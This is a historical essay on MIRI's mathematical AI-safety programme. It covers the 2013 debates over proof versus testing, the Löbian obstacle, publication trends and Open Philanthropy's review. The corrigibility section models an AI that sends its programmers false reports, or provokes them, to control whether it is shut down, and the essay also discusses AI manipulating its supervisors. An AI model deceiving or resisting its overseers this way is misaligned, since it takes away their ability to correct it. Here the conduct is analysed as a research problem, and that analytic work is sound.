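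Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would end up with a middling level of assurance. If engineers understood a superintelligence well enough to justify a 90% chance that it would work, he argued, they could probably raise that to 99.99999% with slightly more effort. He added that statistical testing would not get them even to 90%.

This is an all-or-nothing view of what engineers can know, not of how good the future will be. If it is right, research that would raise justified confidence from 40% to 60% is hardly worth doing. In his critique, Karnofsky had quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai that gives a good reason to doubt this view. Dai pointed out that cryptographers often discover that a security proof contains a mistake or relies on the wrong definition of "security". So a proof can also leave people only moderately confident.

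Yudkowsky had a better argument for proof, based on self-modification. He wanted to prove theorems about the AI's own reasoning. He did not expect to prove any about the outside world, because he thought first-order logic described it badly. The proofs were meant to keep each rewrite of the AI's code from adding a separate chance of error. If every rewrite has an independent probability *p* of permanently corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, that is about 37% after a thousand rewrites and less than 0.005% after ten thousand. That May, MIRI had written about a billion rewrites. For the goals to have a 90% chance of surviving that many, *p* would have to be about one in ten billion, which no realistic amount of testing could establish.

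The argument requires an AI that rewrites itself very often and that nobody can repair. It does not depend on fragility, because rewrites that changed the goals only slightly would still cause value drift inside a single machine.

### When an AI outgrows its tests

To explain why tests might stop being informative, Yudkowsky returned to his 2004 example of an AI that covers the solar system with smiley faces. While the AI can produce smiles only by making people happy, its makers see ten thousand good results in a row. Once it can manufacture the faces directly, it does that instead of making people happy.

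Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought it must have a very brittle picture of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between a smile and happiness. He said it had achieved its goal both before and after the change, and its programmers had misunderstood that goal.

Yudkowsky feared mistaken goals more than mistaken beliefs. An AI that believes objects fall upwards will soon make bad predictions, then either correct itself or stop working. But failed predictions will not expose an error in its goals.

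Yudkowsky made a similar point about concepts. He argued that an AI would learn many of our concepts because they help it predict things, but that it would not need to decide whether Terri Schiavo was still a person. Schiavo was an American woman whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive in a vegetative state. Steinhardt thought an AI would form such concepts in order to predict people, although nothing would connect them to its actions. Yudkowsky replied that the useful concept for prediction was what people would agree to, including everything they could be tricked into. Barnett and MIRI later debated much of the same question in their dispute over GPT-4.

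Amodei suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first fail for ordinary reasons, so safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky thought an AI has to work to be safe but can work without being safe. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, and that an AI unable to cope with change would never become a superintelligence. His argument is convincing about an AI's skills but not about its goals, since the smile-maker copes with change extremely well. Still, if an AI passed through many small changes on the way to superintelligence, its makers would have many chances to discover its real goals.

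Yudkowsky came close to conceding this. He said that if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could "plot on neat charts", he would be much more optimistic about civilisation handling the problem. But he did not expect the troubles that follow an intelligence explosion to appear before it. The forecast that he said would change his outlook was about suddenness, not the fragility of value. Anyone who did expect gradually growing disasters would have had good reason to collect and study the small ones.

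Yudkowsky already had a small example. When Bostrom consulted him about a handbook chapter on machine ethics, Yudkowsky had imagined a bank using an opaque neural network to approve loans. The bank did not let the network use race, but the network still rejected black applicants by using something correlated with race. He said that something very similar had since happened.

Such a system is partially misaligned, because it may judge most loans sensibly while treating one group unjustly. Yudkowsky called the example "extremely crude and basic", and said that the problems of contemporary machine ethics were "not very interesting or complicated". He mentioned it mainly to show that developers did not prioritize making their systems understandable. The transcript's most direct explanation of why MIRI passed over such failures is that he considered them intellectually shallow, though he did not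 say they were harmless.

### Human supervision and better tools

Partway through, Karnofsky objected that everyone seemed to assume that someone would give an AI a utility function and set it running. He expected a long period of testing first. Amodei then listed some ways of keeping an AI's values close to human ones. Its makers could use a form of indirect normativity by writing a "meta-utility function", a rule for working out what the AI's goals should be. They could have it explain its plans and learn from people's reactions, or they could change its design gradually so that it never moved far from human values.

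Yudkowsky was very sceptical of the gradual approach. He thought a team might plausibly use human supervision for a time if it basically understood the ideal goal but did not trust itself to get everything right at the first attempt. He said the team should use whatever abilities the AI had in this interim state to get out of that state. With a mature theory, the team would calculate when further supervision had become more dangerous than letting the AI run unsupervised.

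His plan therefore included a half-trusted AI under human control, but only as a stage to leave quickly. Anyone following this plan would have had little reason to study how people could live well alongside such an AI for a century. His main fear was manipulation. He thought an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to manipulate its supervisors, and that manipulation was very hard to define precisely enough to forbid.

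Amodei was more confident that people would notice trouble. He argued that a person can stop taking a tool's advice, so the dangerous case is a long run of good advice followed by one catastrophic recommendation. A tool whose plans "veered off gradually" would not be nearly as dangerous. This resembles Yudkowsky's remark about a series of disasters. Both men assumed that gradual trouble gives people a warning they can act on, but they disagreed about how likely gradual trouble was. Neither discussed a gradual failure in which people see things getting worse but carry on because they depend on the machines or cannot agree to stop. The all-or-nothing picture therefore cannot fully explain the neglect of this kind of failure, since Amodei criticized that picture and overlooked the failure too.

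Yudkowsky gave an example of a warning that would be missed. People ask a tool to design a facility for making proteins that would cure malaria, and the design includes a small AI with a harmless-sounding label. The addition isn't hidden, but the tool's explanation is too hard to follow, so they go ahead. Amodei thought good methods for reading a machine's internal state would reveal the extra AI, because the tool would predict a different future with it than without it. Yudkowsky granted that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the disagreement.

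The history of AI has so far supported Yudkowsky's view on transparency, which was that developers first look for algorithms that work and only afterwards try to understand them. He was less well informed about which algorithms would work. He thought the old, mysterious kind of neural network had lost, and Steinhardt told him that neural networks were "the hottest thing around".

### Theory now or experiments later

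Karnofsky accepted that people would eventually have to solve the philosophical problems MIRI cared about. He wanted to wait until they could use more advanced AI as a laboratory, because he thought the problems were too hard without it. Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast to leave time for this, and that an AI able to help with such problems might not be safe.

Steinhardt's example of a helpful tool was a machine that understood English as well as people do and answered questions. Amodei was surprised that Yudkowsky did not call a version without goals impossible. Yudkowsky said it would take fifty years longer to build than Friendly AI. He expected powerful AI to help design itself, and thought it could not do so without goals. He added that people could build almost anything in two hundred years, even a superintelligence that did not believe in the number 17. His argument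 for starting with theory therefore depended heavily on time being limited.

Language models that answer questions in ordinary English reached the public in 2022, when nobody had a theory of Friendly AI, which is not the order he expected. Whether these models have goals is debatable, but people can use them for research, much as Karnofsky hoped. But developers have since turned them into agents, so the distinction between tools and agents gave less protection than he thought.

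Karnofsky had moved some way towards MIRI well before that. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) describes his change from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk, and his longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. He had assumed that AI experts stayed silent because they had strong counterarguments. After he got to know people in the field and saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he decided that most had never considered the question. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and now thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning seemed to him to make transparency extremely hard. He gave no sign of adopting the all-or-nothing picture, and he still saw some potential in tools.

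### Why MIRI chose these problems

The Löbian obstacle, one of MIRI's central mathematical problems, arises when an AI tries to prove it can trust a successor that reasons as it does. MIRI expected a single attempt at building safe AI, but Yudkowsky explicitly denied that it had chosen this problem as the one most likely to ruin that attempt. Steinhardt had thought any safe AI would have to overcome the obstacle. Yudkowsky told him that the obstacle might never come up in the real theory of AI, or that it might have a simple solution nobody had thought of. MIRI valued the problem because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on and gave MIRI a way to start thinking about how an AI reasons about itself.

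MIRI had given this reason before he used it to answer his critics. The strategy it published that April cited the Löbian obstacle as an example of a question that researchers could state precisely enough to treat as mathematics (MIRI, 2013). MIRI hoped eventually to turn all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI into mathematical ones.

The preference for crisp problems affected which subjects got attention. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn its goals from people. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real problem, but he had no problem in that area as crisp as the Löbian obstacle. He also proposed studying how to build an agent that does not resist being switched off, which Steinhardt thought was premature. Yudkowsky estimated that the meta-utility function was only 10% of the work on Friendly AI, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI so that the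 function would keep working as the AI improved itself. His priorities were therefore based more on the intelligence explosion he expected than on the difficulty of describing human values.

The two sides also disagreed about how to involve outsiders. Amodei thought academics needed only a plain description of a problem and a reason to care about it. Yudkowsky expected that he would have to solve between half and four fifths of a problem before anyone else would finish it. Karnofsky thought the whole task was too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky, and wanted a field as large and open as string theory. Yudkowsky could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build a dangerous one five years earlier.

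Muehlhauser said that his reasons for moving MIRI from strategy to technical research were more varied than Yudkowsky's. He said that nobody else was doing the technical work, and that it attracted cleverer people than strategy research did, who could then think about strategy too. It also gave MIRI more standing with academics, and other organisations had taken over much of the institute's earlier work. Finally, he hoped to learn how many AI designs close to a Friendly one would be worse than a paperclip maximiser, a question that makes sense only if some failures are much worse than others.

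Almost any small research institute would want good recruits and academic respect, whatever its leaders believed about the future. MIRI particularly needed them after a well-known charity evaluator criticised its output and lack of endorsements. Nobody at the meeting said the critique had prompted the change of direction, but Karnofsky later credited MIRI with addressing some of his complaints, especially about its lack of focus.

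Beliefs about the future still limited what MIRI regarded as useful. In the January conversation, Muehlhauser mentioned his draft about "trustworthy autonomous programs", which presented AI safety as the problem of preventing serious errors in software that people increasingly relied on. Some people were unenthusiastic because they feared it would lead researchers to do work that was "barely valuable at all". Steinhardt favoured this framing. He rejected several of MIRI's views about self-improving AI but still thought the safety problem very important, so he saw no need to persuade researchers of those views first.

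Muehlhauser was open to the idea but doubted that it would interest people in the problems Yudkowsky thought useful. At MIRI's workshops, he had noticed that people who treated the puzzles as pure mathematics could work all day on something closely related that had no value for Friendly AI. Most of the new results came from people who kept asking how an AI would use them. The picture of a self-improving AI thus set the limits of acceptable research, and within those limits MIRI often chose problems because they were precise and appealed to recruits.

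MIRI judged the approach a success, reporting in its *2013 in Review* that it had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all previous years combined. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*, MIRI described academics who accepted that the subject looked important but wanted to know what they and their students could do about it. MIRI was already preparing a technical agenda for them.

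## MIRI's mathematical research programme, 2013 to 2018

MIRI published its technical agenda in 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and later renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). In it, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set three tasks for anyone building an AI more intelligent than people. The builders had to design an agent that would reliably pursue whatever goals it had, give it good goals, and make sure it would help its programmers fix their mistakes, since some mistakes were inevitable. Most of the open problems in the agenda belong to the first task.

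One of these problems is that standard theories of learning place the learner outside the world it studies, but a real AI is part of that world and runs on hardware it can alter. Another concerns choice. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats its copy's move as fixed and chooses betrayal, even though the copy will make the same move. A third problem is that an agent may know exactly how a machine is built and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out, because it has not had time to work out the consequences. Ordinary probability theory does not account for this kind of ignorance, which MIRI called logical uncertainty.

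The last problem in the group is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent can't check everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. MIRI named this problem "Vingean reflection" after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible continuations. The tree is far too big to build, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts approximate.

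Soares and Fallenstein wrote that, with the stakes so high, even extensive testing was "insufficient" without a formal account of why the system should go on working. In one experiment, an evolutionary program that had to make an oscillator turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts its designers thought relevant.

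Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with safe AI in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI, so their list is not a ranking of dangers. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because plenty of people already worked on it. They admitted that most of the work of aligning a real system could hardly begin before anyone had a design for one. They did not insist on solving everything in advance, since early AIs might do some of the remaining research if people could trust them.

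### A billion rewrites

The problem of trusting a successor seemed urgent because MIRI had used the figure of a billion self-modifications in a row in its 2013 theses. If each self-modification has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals, the chance that they remain intact after *n* self-modifications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*.

| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Chance that the goals survive a billion rewrites | Flawless tests needed to support that error rate |
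|---|---|---|
| One in a million | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 3 million |
| One in a billion | about 37% | 3 billion |
| One in ten billion | about 90% | 30 billion |
| One in a hundred billion | about 99% | 300 billion |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that after *N* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*N*. Even to establish the 37% chance, testers would need three times as many rewrites as the AI would ever make. The test rewrites would also have to resemble the real ones.

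MIRI expected the AI to rewrite itself too quickly for people to inspect it every thousand rewrites and restore an earlier version, and thought it might resist repair. If so, people could not rely on such checks to limit the harm from an error, and the guarantee had to be in place before the first rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that if a system became superintelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world would depend entirely on how well the original agent had reasoned about those modifications. This was a reason to begin the work decades before anyone had such a machine.

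Proof changes the calculation because it makes the errors shared across rewrites instead of independent. If the AI accepts a rewrite only when it can prove that its goals will survive, the main remaining risk is a mistake in the axioms, the proof checker or the definition of the goals. If the chance of such a mistake is 5%, the goals have a 95% chance of surviving whether the AI rewrites itself once or a billion times. MIRI was therefore looking for a risk that does not grow with every rewrite, rather than for perfect safety.

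An AI's goals could also be preserved through many rewrites without proof. Suppose one rewrite in a million corrupts the goals, and a separate checker catches all but one in a million of the bad ones. The effective error rate is then one in a trillion, and the goals have a 99.9% chance of surviving a billion rewrites. The checker must stay out of the AI's reach, because the original problem returns if the AI rewrites the checker too. An AI that could not be confident enough in its rewrites might also make fewer of them.

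The calculation also treats corruption as all or nothing, since each rewrite either preserves the goals or ruins them. A model of gradual drift gives very different answers, which depend mostly on whether the changes are biased in one direction. If each rewrite moves the goals by a millionth of the distance from "right" to "completely wrong", in a random direction along that line, most of the moves cancel out. After a billion rewrites the typical displacement is √10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or about 3% of the distance. If every move is toward "completely wrong", the goals get there after the first million. The simpler calculation leaves out what might cause such a bias. Someone convinced that value is fragile would answer that 3% is already too much.

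### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described the difficulty with proof in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", which build successors that share their key properties. The simplest such agent acts only when it can prove, in a logical system *T*, that the action will be good.

Suppose this agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot go through the successor's future actions one at a time, so it needs a general argument:

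1. The successor will do something only if *T* proves that doing it is good.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be good.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is the obstacle, because the agent has to prove it within *T*. For every statement φ, it needs a proof of "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, a system like *T* can prove this sentence only when it can already prove φ. A consistent *T* therefore cannot prove the sentence for every φ, because taking φ to be "0 = 1" would give a proof that 0 = 1.

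Löb's result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", and add to *T* the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can deduce that *T* does not prove φ. It can therefore prove its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to *T* leads to a contradiction only if *T* proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, which means that *T* proves φ.

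An agent can still trust a successor that uses weaker logic. Let *T*₀ be the basic system, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent reasoning in *T*₃ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₂, which can approve one in *T*₁, which can approve one in *T*₀, where the chain stops. To allow for a billion rewrites, the first agent would have to start a billion levels up. Each generation would also be able to prove slightly less than its parent, although the rewriting was meant to make the agent more intelligent.

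Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, so a chain of successors need not run out, although each theory is still weaker than the one before. Agents that trust their successors too readily have a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point and can always prove that its successor will press it. The agent leaves the button to its successor, which reasons in the same way, and the button is never pressed.

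Soares and Fallenstein argued that studying proof-based systems was useful even if practical AIs reason with probabilities, because many of the same obstacles carried over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. They added that engineers use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that a careful AI might do the same before rewriting itself.

Later work gives the objection more support. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit FHI's Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the average score they expect from an action. It looks as if the Löbian obstacle came largely from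 demanding certainty, as Steinhardt might have guessed at the 2013 meeting. But the question MIRI cared about, when an agent will keep its goals, is as open for a probabilistic agent as it was for a logical one.

### The shutdown problem

Work on tiling concerns how an AI can keep its goals, which is good only if the goals are right. MIRI also studied the case where the goals are wrong, in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). MIRI announced this report in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and the researchers presented it at a workshop in Austin the following January. The report defines a "corrigible" AI as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction.

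By default, an agent that maximises some score will resist being switched off or given a new goal, because it will usually score higher if it stays on and keeps the goal it has. This is true even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Soares and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem, in which the agent has a shutdown button.

Suppose an AI runs a factory and scores 100 points if nobody presses the button. There is a 30% chance that the programmers will press it. The AI can send them a false report that reduces this chance to 10%, or behave alarmingly and raise it to 90%. Either trick costs 5 of the 100 points if the factory keeps running. The AI's average score then depends on how many points it gets for shutting down when told to:

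| Points for shutting down | Acts normally | Sends a false report | Behaves alarmingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 115 | 100.5 | 144.5 |

If the AI gets 20 points for shutting down, it does best by deceiving its programmers. If it gets 150, it does best by frightening them into switching it off, perhaps by doing real harm. Soares and colleagues proved that the AI will prefer any given deception of this sort if the reward for shutting down is low enough. In the example, the threshold is 77.5 points.

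Setting the reward to exactly 100 removes both temptations, but only while the AI's prospects stay the same. If the factory wins a contract that would raise its score to 200, a reward of 100 is too low again. Armstrong had therefore proposed a correction that adjusts itself, called utility indifference. Write *U*_N for the AI's normal goal and *U*_S for a goal that rewards a safe shutdown. If someone presses the button, the AI receives *U*_S plus a correction *f*, where

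*f* = E[*U*_N | not pressed] − E[*U*_S | pressed]

and E stands for the expected value given the AI's first action. The AI then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and it won't pay even a tiny price to change the odds.

This correction still goes wrong in two ways. Suppose the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. Now let it build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given that it isn't pressed is 10, and the correction gives the AI the same score if the button is pressed. The AI therefore builds the arm, as if arranging to be shut down after tails made heads more likely.

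The other failure matters more for a machine that builds other machines. Suppose the AI is writing software for heavy construction equipment, and leaving out the shutdown code would gain it 1 point on its normal goal but lose it 1,000 points on the shutdown goal. The correction gives back the 1,000 points and adds the 1, so the AI leaves the code out. It has no reason to make sure the machines it builds will obey the shutdown button. Later researchers improved the method, but agents built with it still had no reason to look after equipment they would need only during a shutdown.

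Soares and colleagues set five requirements for an AI with a shutdown command. It should shut down when told to, not try to prevent the command, not try to cause it, build only successors that also obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They had no solution that met all five, and they noticed that the last two conflict, because keeping every new machine obedient takes time and effort and nobody had specified how much the AI should devote to this.

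Soares and colleagues also rejected the easier option of penalising deception, because an AI with an incentive to deceive would search for tricks that the definition of deception didn't cover. If a toaster burns the bread, they wrote, you don't add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents their results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. The results are therefore hard to escape for any agent that maximises expected utility, but they show little about other kinds of agent. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether.

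This work suggests that MIRI took flawed AIs seriously despite its all-or-nothing picture. In the shutdown model, *U*_N is only the programmers' "first stab" at describing what they want. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to make an AI correctable was "sufficient reason to give up on a project". Anyone who believes that small errors are ruinous has a strong reason to want an AI whose errors people can fix, and a solution would have allowed many attempts instead of one. In 2016 MIRI's Jessica Taylor also proposed "quantilizers", agents that choose at random from, say, the best tenth of ordinary actions instead of searching for the very best. This limits the damage a slightly wrong goal can do.

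MIRI did not study how good or bad a flawed AI would be if it stayed flawed. *Corrigibility* contains no measure of how far *U*_N is from what people want, or of how good a world run according to it would be. Its mathematics is about keeping it possible to correct the flaw.

### Counting the papers

MIRI's list of publications has 65 entries for 2013 to 2016, not counting books. The table puts each entry under one subject, judged mainly by its title, and uses the year MIRI gives, even if a journal published the paper later. The full and abridged versions of one paper count separately, as they do on MIRI's list.

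| Subject | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference, self-trust and tiling | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Logical uncertainty, induction and world-models | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Decision theory and games between programs | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Human values, correction and limits on AI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Forecasting, strategy and history | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
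| Surveys, agendas, ethics and the general case for concern | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| All entries | 22 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 65 |

Some entries could go in a different row. Andrew Critch's 2016 paper, for instance, is listed here under games, but it generalises Löb's theorem as well as applying it to cooperation between programs. Moving such entries would hardly affect the overall pattern. The first three rows, which cover the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason, contain 36 of the 65 entries. Forecasting and strategy fall from five entries in 2013 to none in 2016.

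Tiling is a theory of value drift, since it concerns when an agent's goals will survive a long series of changes. But it always assumes a single line of descent, in which each agent deliberately designs one successor. None of the 65 titles concerns changing values in a society or selection among competing AIs, the processes that worried Bostrom in 2002 and interested Hanson in 2008.

MIRI also studied groups of agents. In one 2014 paper, programs read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, which causes problems elsewhere, guarantees that two of these programs will cooperate. A 2013 model describes rival teams racing to build AI. But the players in these models have fixed goals, so the researchers studied how the players would act and not how their goals might change.

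The list from before 2013 is more varied. It includes two papers from 2010, one by Shulman on the evolution of "superorganisms" among uploaded minds and another on the economics of minds that run as software. Yudkowsky, MIRI's leading thinker, had published *Value is Fragile* the year before, so his belief in the fragility of value can't be the whole reason why MIRI stopped publishing work on populations of minds.

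### Why strategy gave way to mathematics

Muehlhauser gave a more practical reason in MIRI's strategy for 2013. He wrote that good strategic research was hard to buy. Very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to do it, and newcomers could not easily catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. Mathematics could also attract academic attention more easily.

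A commenter objected that new researchers did not need to reach the level of Yudkowsky and Shulman. They only had to catch up with the public work before producing public research of their own, whereas knowledge the two men had not published did little to build a research community. The commenter also saw no argument that academic interest in the mathematics was as valuable as academic interest in strategy. Without one, the fact that interest in the mathematics was easier to attract was a weak reason to favour it.

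Muehlhauser agreed that newcomers could contribute, but he said he had tried many times to get the two men's existing analysis into print. He said more money would not make them write faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up the notes had mostly failed, and although the interviews worked better when Muehlhauser did them himself, he was too busy running the institute. It was also not obvious that strategy was the best use of Yudkowsky's time. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI, the most common answer was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

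This explains the decline in strategy papers well, without reference to how good or bad the future will be, but it doesn't explain why the mathematics was about self-modification in a single agent. Soares and Fallenstein's criteria help a little more. Few researchers were studying value drift among competing AIs, and Hanson had shown in 2008 that they could start on it with existing mathematics, but the subject did badly on the requirement that results should help people design an aligned system. That requirement is a sensible way to choose problems only if the future depends mainly on how somebody designs one system, a forecast Hanson had disputed. So the all-or-nothing picture probably influenced the choice of mathematical problems more than the decision to do mathematics.

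### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy paid for an unusually thorough outside review of the programme. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a computer system can reason about systems like itself. Four technical advisers reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote further reviews. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance.

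Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years unsupervised. The reviewers thought most of the work was nontrivial but unimpressive. One paper, in which Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had a proof assistant reason about its own logic, did impress its outside reviewer. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

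There are reasons to doubt that this verdict was neutral. Amodei and Steinhardt, two of the four advisers, had argued against MIRI's approach at the 2013 meeting. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about the work, but he had collaborated with MIRI. At Open Philanthropy's request, the sample favoured newer staff. It included logical induction, MIRI's most ambitious work in these years, only as an unpublished result that nobody outside MIRI had reviewed. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, their reaction was weak evidence about the quality of the research.

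The doubt about relevance has held up better than the comparison with a graduate student. Deep learning went on to produce all the leading AI systems, so the reviewers' most pessimistic case seems to be coming true. None of MIRI's theorems gives developers a way to determine such a system's goals.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early. It also wanted to support a group that thought catastrophic accidents more likely than others in the field did, so that somebody would be looking for ways standard approaches might fail. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date and planned to double its research team again.

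Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, after a machine-learning researcher had given it a very favourable review of logical induction. In February 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*).

In May 2016 MIRI started a second agenda, on systems descended from existing machine learning, and in 2017 it began a new line of research. It kept most of that research private, so its publications are a poor guide to how much work it did after 2017. In December 2020 it announced that the newer research had largely failed and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main effort. MIRI was not judging the earlier mathematics, which a few of its researchers continued. The latest mathematical papers on MIRI's list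 date from 2021, and all seven of its entries for 2024 and 2025 are about the evaluation or governance of AI.

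## Research on near misses and outcomes worse than extinction

MIRI's work on the shutdown button aimed to keep a flawed AI correctable, but left open how bad the flaw might be. Muehlhauser had hoped to learn how many nearly Friendly AIs would be worse than a paperclip maximiser. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the 2013 meeting, he also asked how much extra work a team would need to get past them once it could build general AI. He did not expect to learn this "from a philosopher's chair" and thought people would have to try building such systems.

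A few people tried to study outcomes worse than extinction by reasoning alone. Their main worry was the near miss, an AI whose goals are close to the intended ones but differ in a way that matters. They thought it might be worse than an AI with no interest in people, because it could fill the universe with miserable minds, which they considered worse than an empty universe.

### How a small error could produce suffering

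By May 2012 a game developer had posted *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* on LessWrong, arguing that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs whose makers never tried to make them friendly. In one example, an AI truly loves humanity but decides that it should put people down like a sick old dog, based on reasoning too long for anyone to check. It releases a virus that makes people intensely happy until they die. The developer compared the search for Friendly AI to crossing a minefield with a detector that works by hitting the ground. A reader objected that people are not competent enough to get that close to friendliness, and are far more likely to build an AI that simply kills everyone.

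Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, explained the mechanism more fully in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI built only to make paperclips may kill people for their atoms, but it then makes paperclips, which feel nothing. An AI instructed to fill the universe with happy creatures will make as many minds as it can. If its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, those minds might live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik calls this case MisconfiguredMinds.

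The AI's competence makes the error worse, because it carries out the wrong instruction across whole galaxies. A near miss is like typing the wrong address into a satellite navigation device. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to part of Bostrom's book, contrasts this mistake with connecting the device's wires wrongly. A miswired device probably won't work, but one with the wrong address will guide you quite well to the wrong place.

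Tomasik's more extreme case, SignFlip, is an AI that has a perfect formula *V* for human values but with a minus sign in front. The AI therefore minimizes *V*, and a more accurate formula leads to a worse result. If someone persuaded people to care about insects, *V* would include insect welfare, and the AI would torment ants and cockroaches as well.

Tomasik found a real error of this kind in the 2016 US presidential campaign. Hackers sent John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, a fake Google security warning. A campaign aide, Charles Delavan, meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

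An indifferent AI might cause suffering too. Lukas Gloor worked at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), he pointed out that an indifferent AI might build robot workers, or simulate the evolution of life, in ways that created minds able to suffer. He suspected the suffering would be worse if the AI's goal were easy to satisfy. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to turn almost everything into paperclips, whereas a "paperclip protector" that guards a single clip could spend the rest of the universe's resources on research and defence.

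Tomasik was also unsure that near misses are the worst outcomes overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid creating the worst agonies, such as those of an animal being eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would simulate such agonies whenever that was useful.

### When a better chance of success makes things worse

Tomasik compared near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. The risk likewise peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect research. With no research, nobody points an AI towards human values, so there is almost no risk of a near miss, and with perfect research there is none.

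A simple model shows what this could mean for the value of research. Let success be worth +100, an indifferent AI 0 and a near miss −100. To succeed, a team has to point its AI towards human values and then get the details right. Suppose it has the same chance *q* of managing each step, and that more research raises *q*. If it fails at the start, it gets an indifferent AI, and if it fails only on the details, it gets a near miss. The chance of success is then *q*², the chance of a near miss is *q*(1 − *q*), and

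expected value = 100*q*² − 100*q*(1 − *q*) = 100*q*(2*q* − 1)

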